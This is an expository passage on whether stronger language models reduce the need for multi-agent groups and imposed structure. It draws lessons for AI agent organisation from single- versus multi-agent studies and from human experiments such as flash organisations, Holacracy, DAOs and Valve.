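Some researchers expect stronger models to need less imposed structure. Dochkina compares weak models to an orchestra of beginners, which plays better with a conductor, and cites the finding that free choice of roles helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 but hurt GLM-5. Results from two models are weak evidence for a general threshold of capability above which free choice helps.

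Stronger models may also reduce the need for groups. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, found that the advantage of groups over single agents shrank as models improved. They recommend combining the two in a system that passes requests between a single agent and a group. This raised accuracy by 1.1 to 12 per cent and cut costs by up to 20 per cent.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turned each member of a group into a set of instructions that one agent could call on when needed. On three benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step questions, the single agent was about as accurate as the group, used 54 per cent fewer tokens and had half the delay. The paper compares the approach's limits to the way similar memories interfere with one another in people. The benchmarks consist of short tasks,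 so they can't show whether one agent could replace a group on a job that takes days.

As models improve, people give them larger jobs. One agent with a stronger model may fix a program that once needed five, but OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem with a model stronger than its public ones. Groups could therefore disappear from today's typical jobs while growing on the hardest ones. Separate agents may also survive because users with conflicting interests may not trust a shared one, even though Paliskara and colleagues found that one agent served several users better than separate agents did.

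### What human organisations suggest

In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine and colleagues (2017) hired freelancers online, most of whom had never worked together, into temporary organisations that designed products and built software and a game. A computer system defined roles, teams and a hierarchy separately from the people who filled them, and members could propose changes to the structure during the work. The projects show that temporary groups can do complex work, but not that they can do it without a hierarchy or better than a lasting team. Replacing the freelancers with AI agents would remove the delay of hiring, but not the loss at each handoff.

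Holacracy is closer to a holarchy. It gives authority to roles instead of managers, groups the roles into nested circles, and has a written constitution that sets out how to change them. Medium, an online publishing company, dropped it in 2016, saying that large projects across several circles took too long to agree on and that the rules required a lot of record-keeping. The shoe retailer Zappos, its best-known adopter, later moved away from it too. Agents could easily keep the records and follow the extra rules, but they would still have to reach agreement across circles. Two companies are a small sample, and firms abandon management methods for many reasons.

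Blockchain organisations, known as DAOs, tried to remove hierarchy by letting members vote with digital tokens. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Leaders Count on Self-Organisation?* reports that influence concentrated again in data on thousands of DAOs, often because a few people accumulated many tokens. The article also says that employees at the games company Valve choose their own projects, but that its founder still shapes the organisation, particularly through hiring.

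Agents with a single owner have no reason to accumulate tokens, and the owner can fix the number of votes each agent gets. In a market with many owners, reputation could have a similar effect to tokens, because an agent with a long record gets more work, which makes its record longer. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that erasing some old records could keep buyers from concentrating on a few established agents, though this would also discard useful information.

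INSEAD Knowledge adds that ant colonies are a misleading model for companies. Their simple rules work because natural selection eliminated the colonies whose rules failed, and companies can't wait for that. Designers of AI agents can do something similar much faster by running hundreds of copies of a group on the same job, each under different rules, and keeping the rules that work. Self-organisation might therefore suit agents better than it suits people, as long as the test jobs resemble the real ones and someone can score the results.
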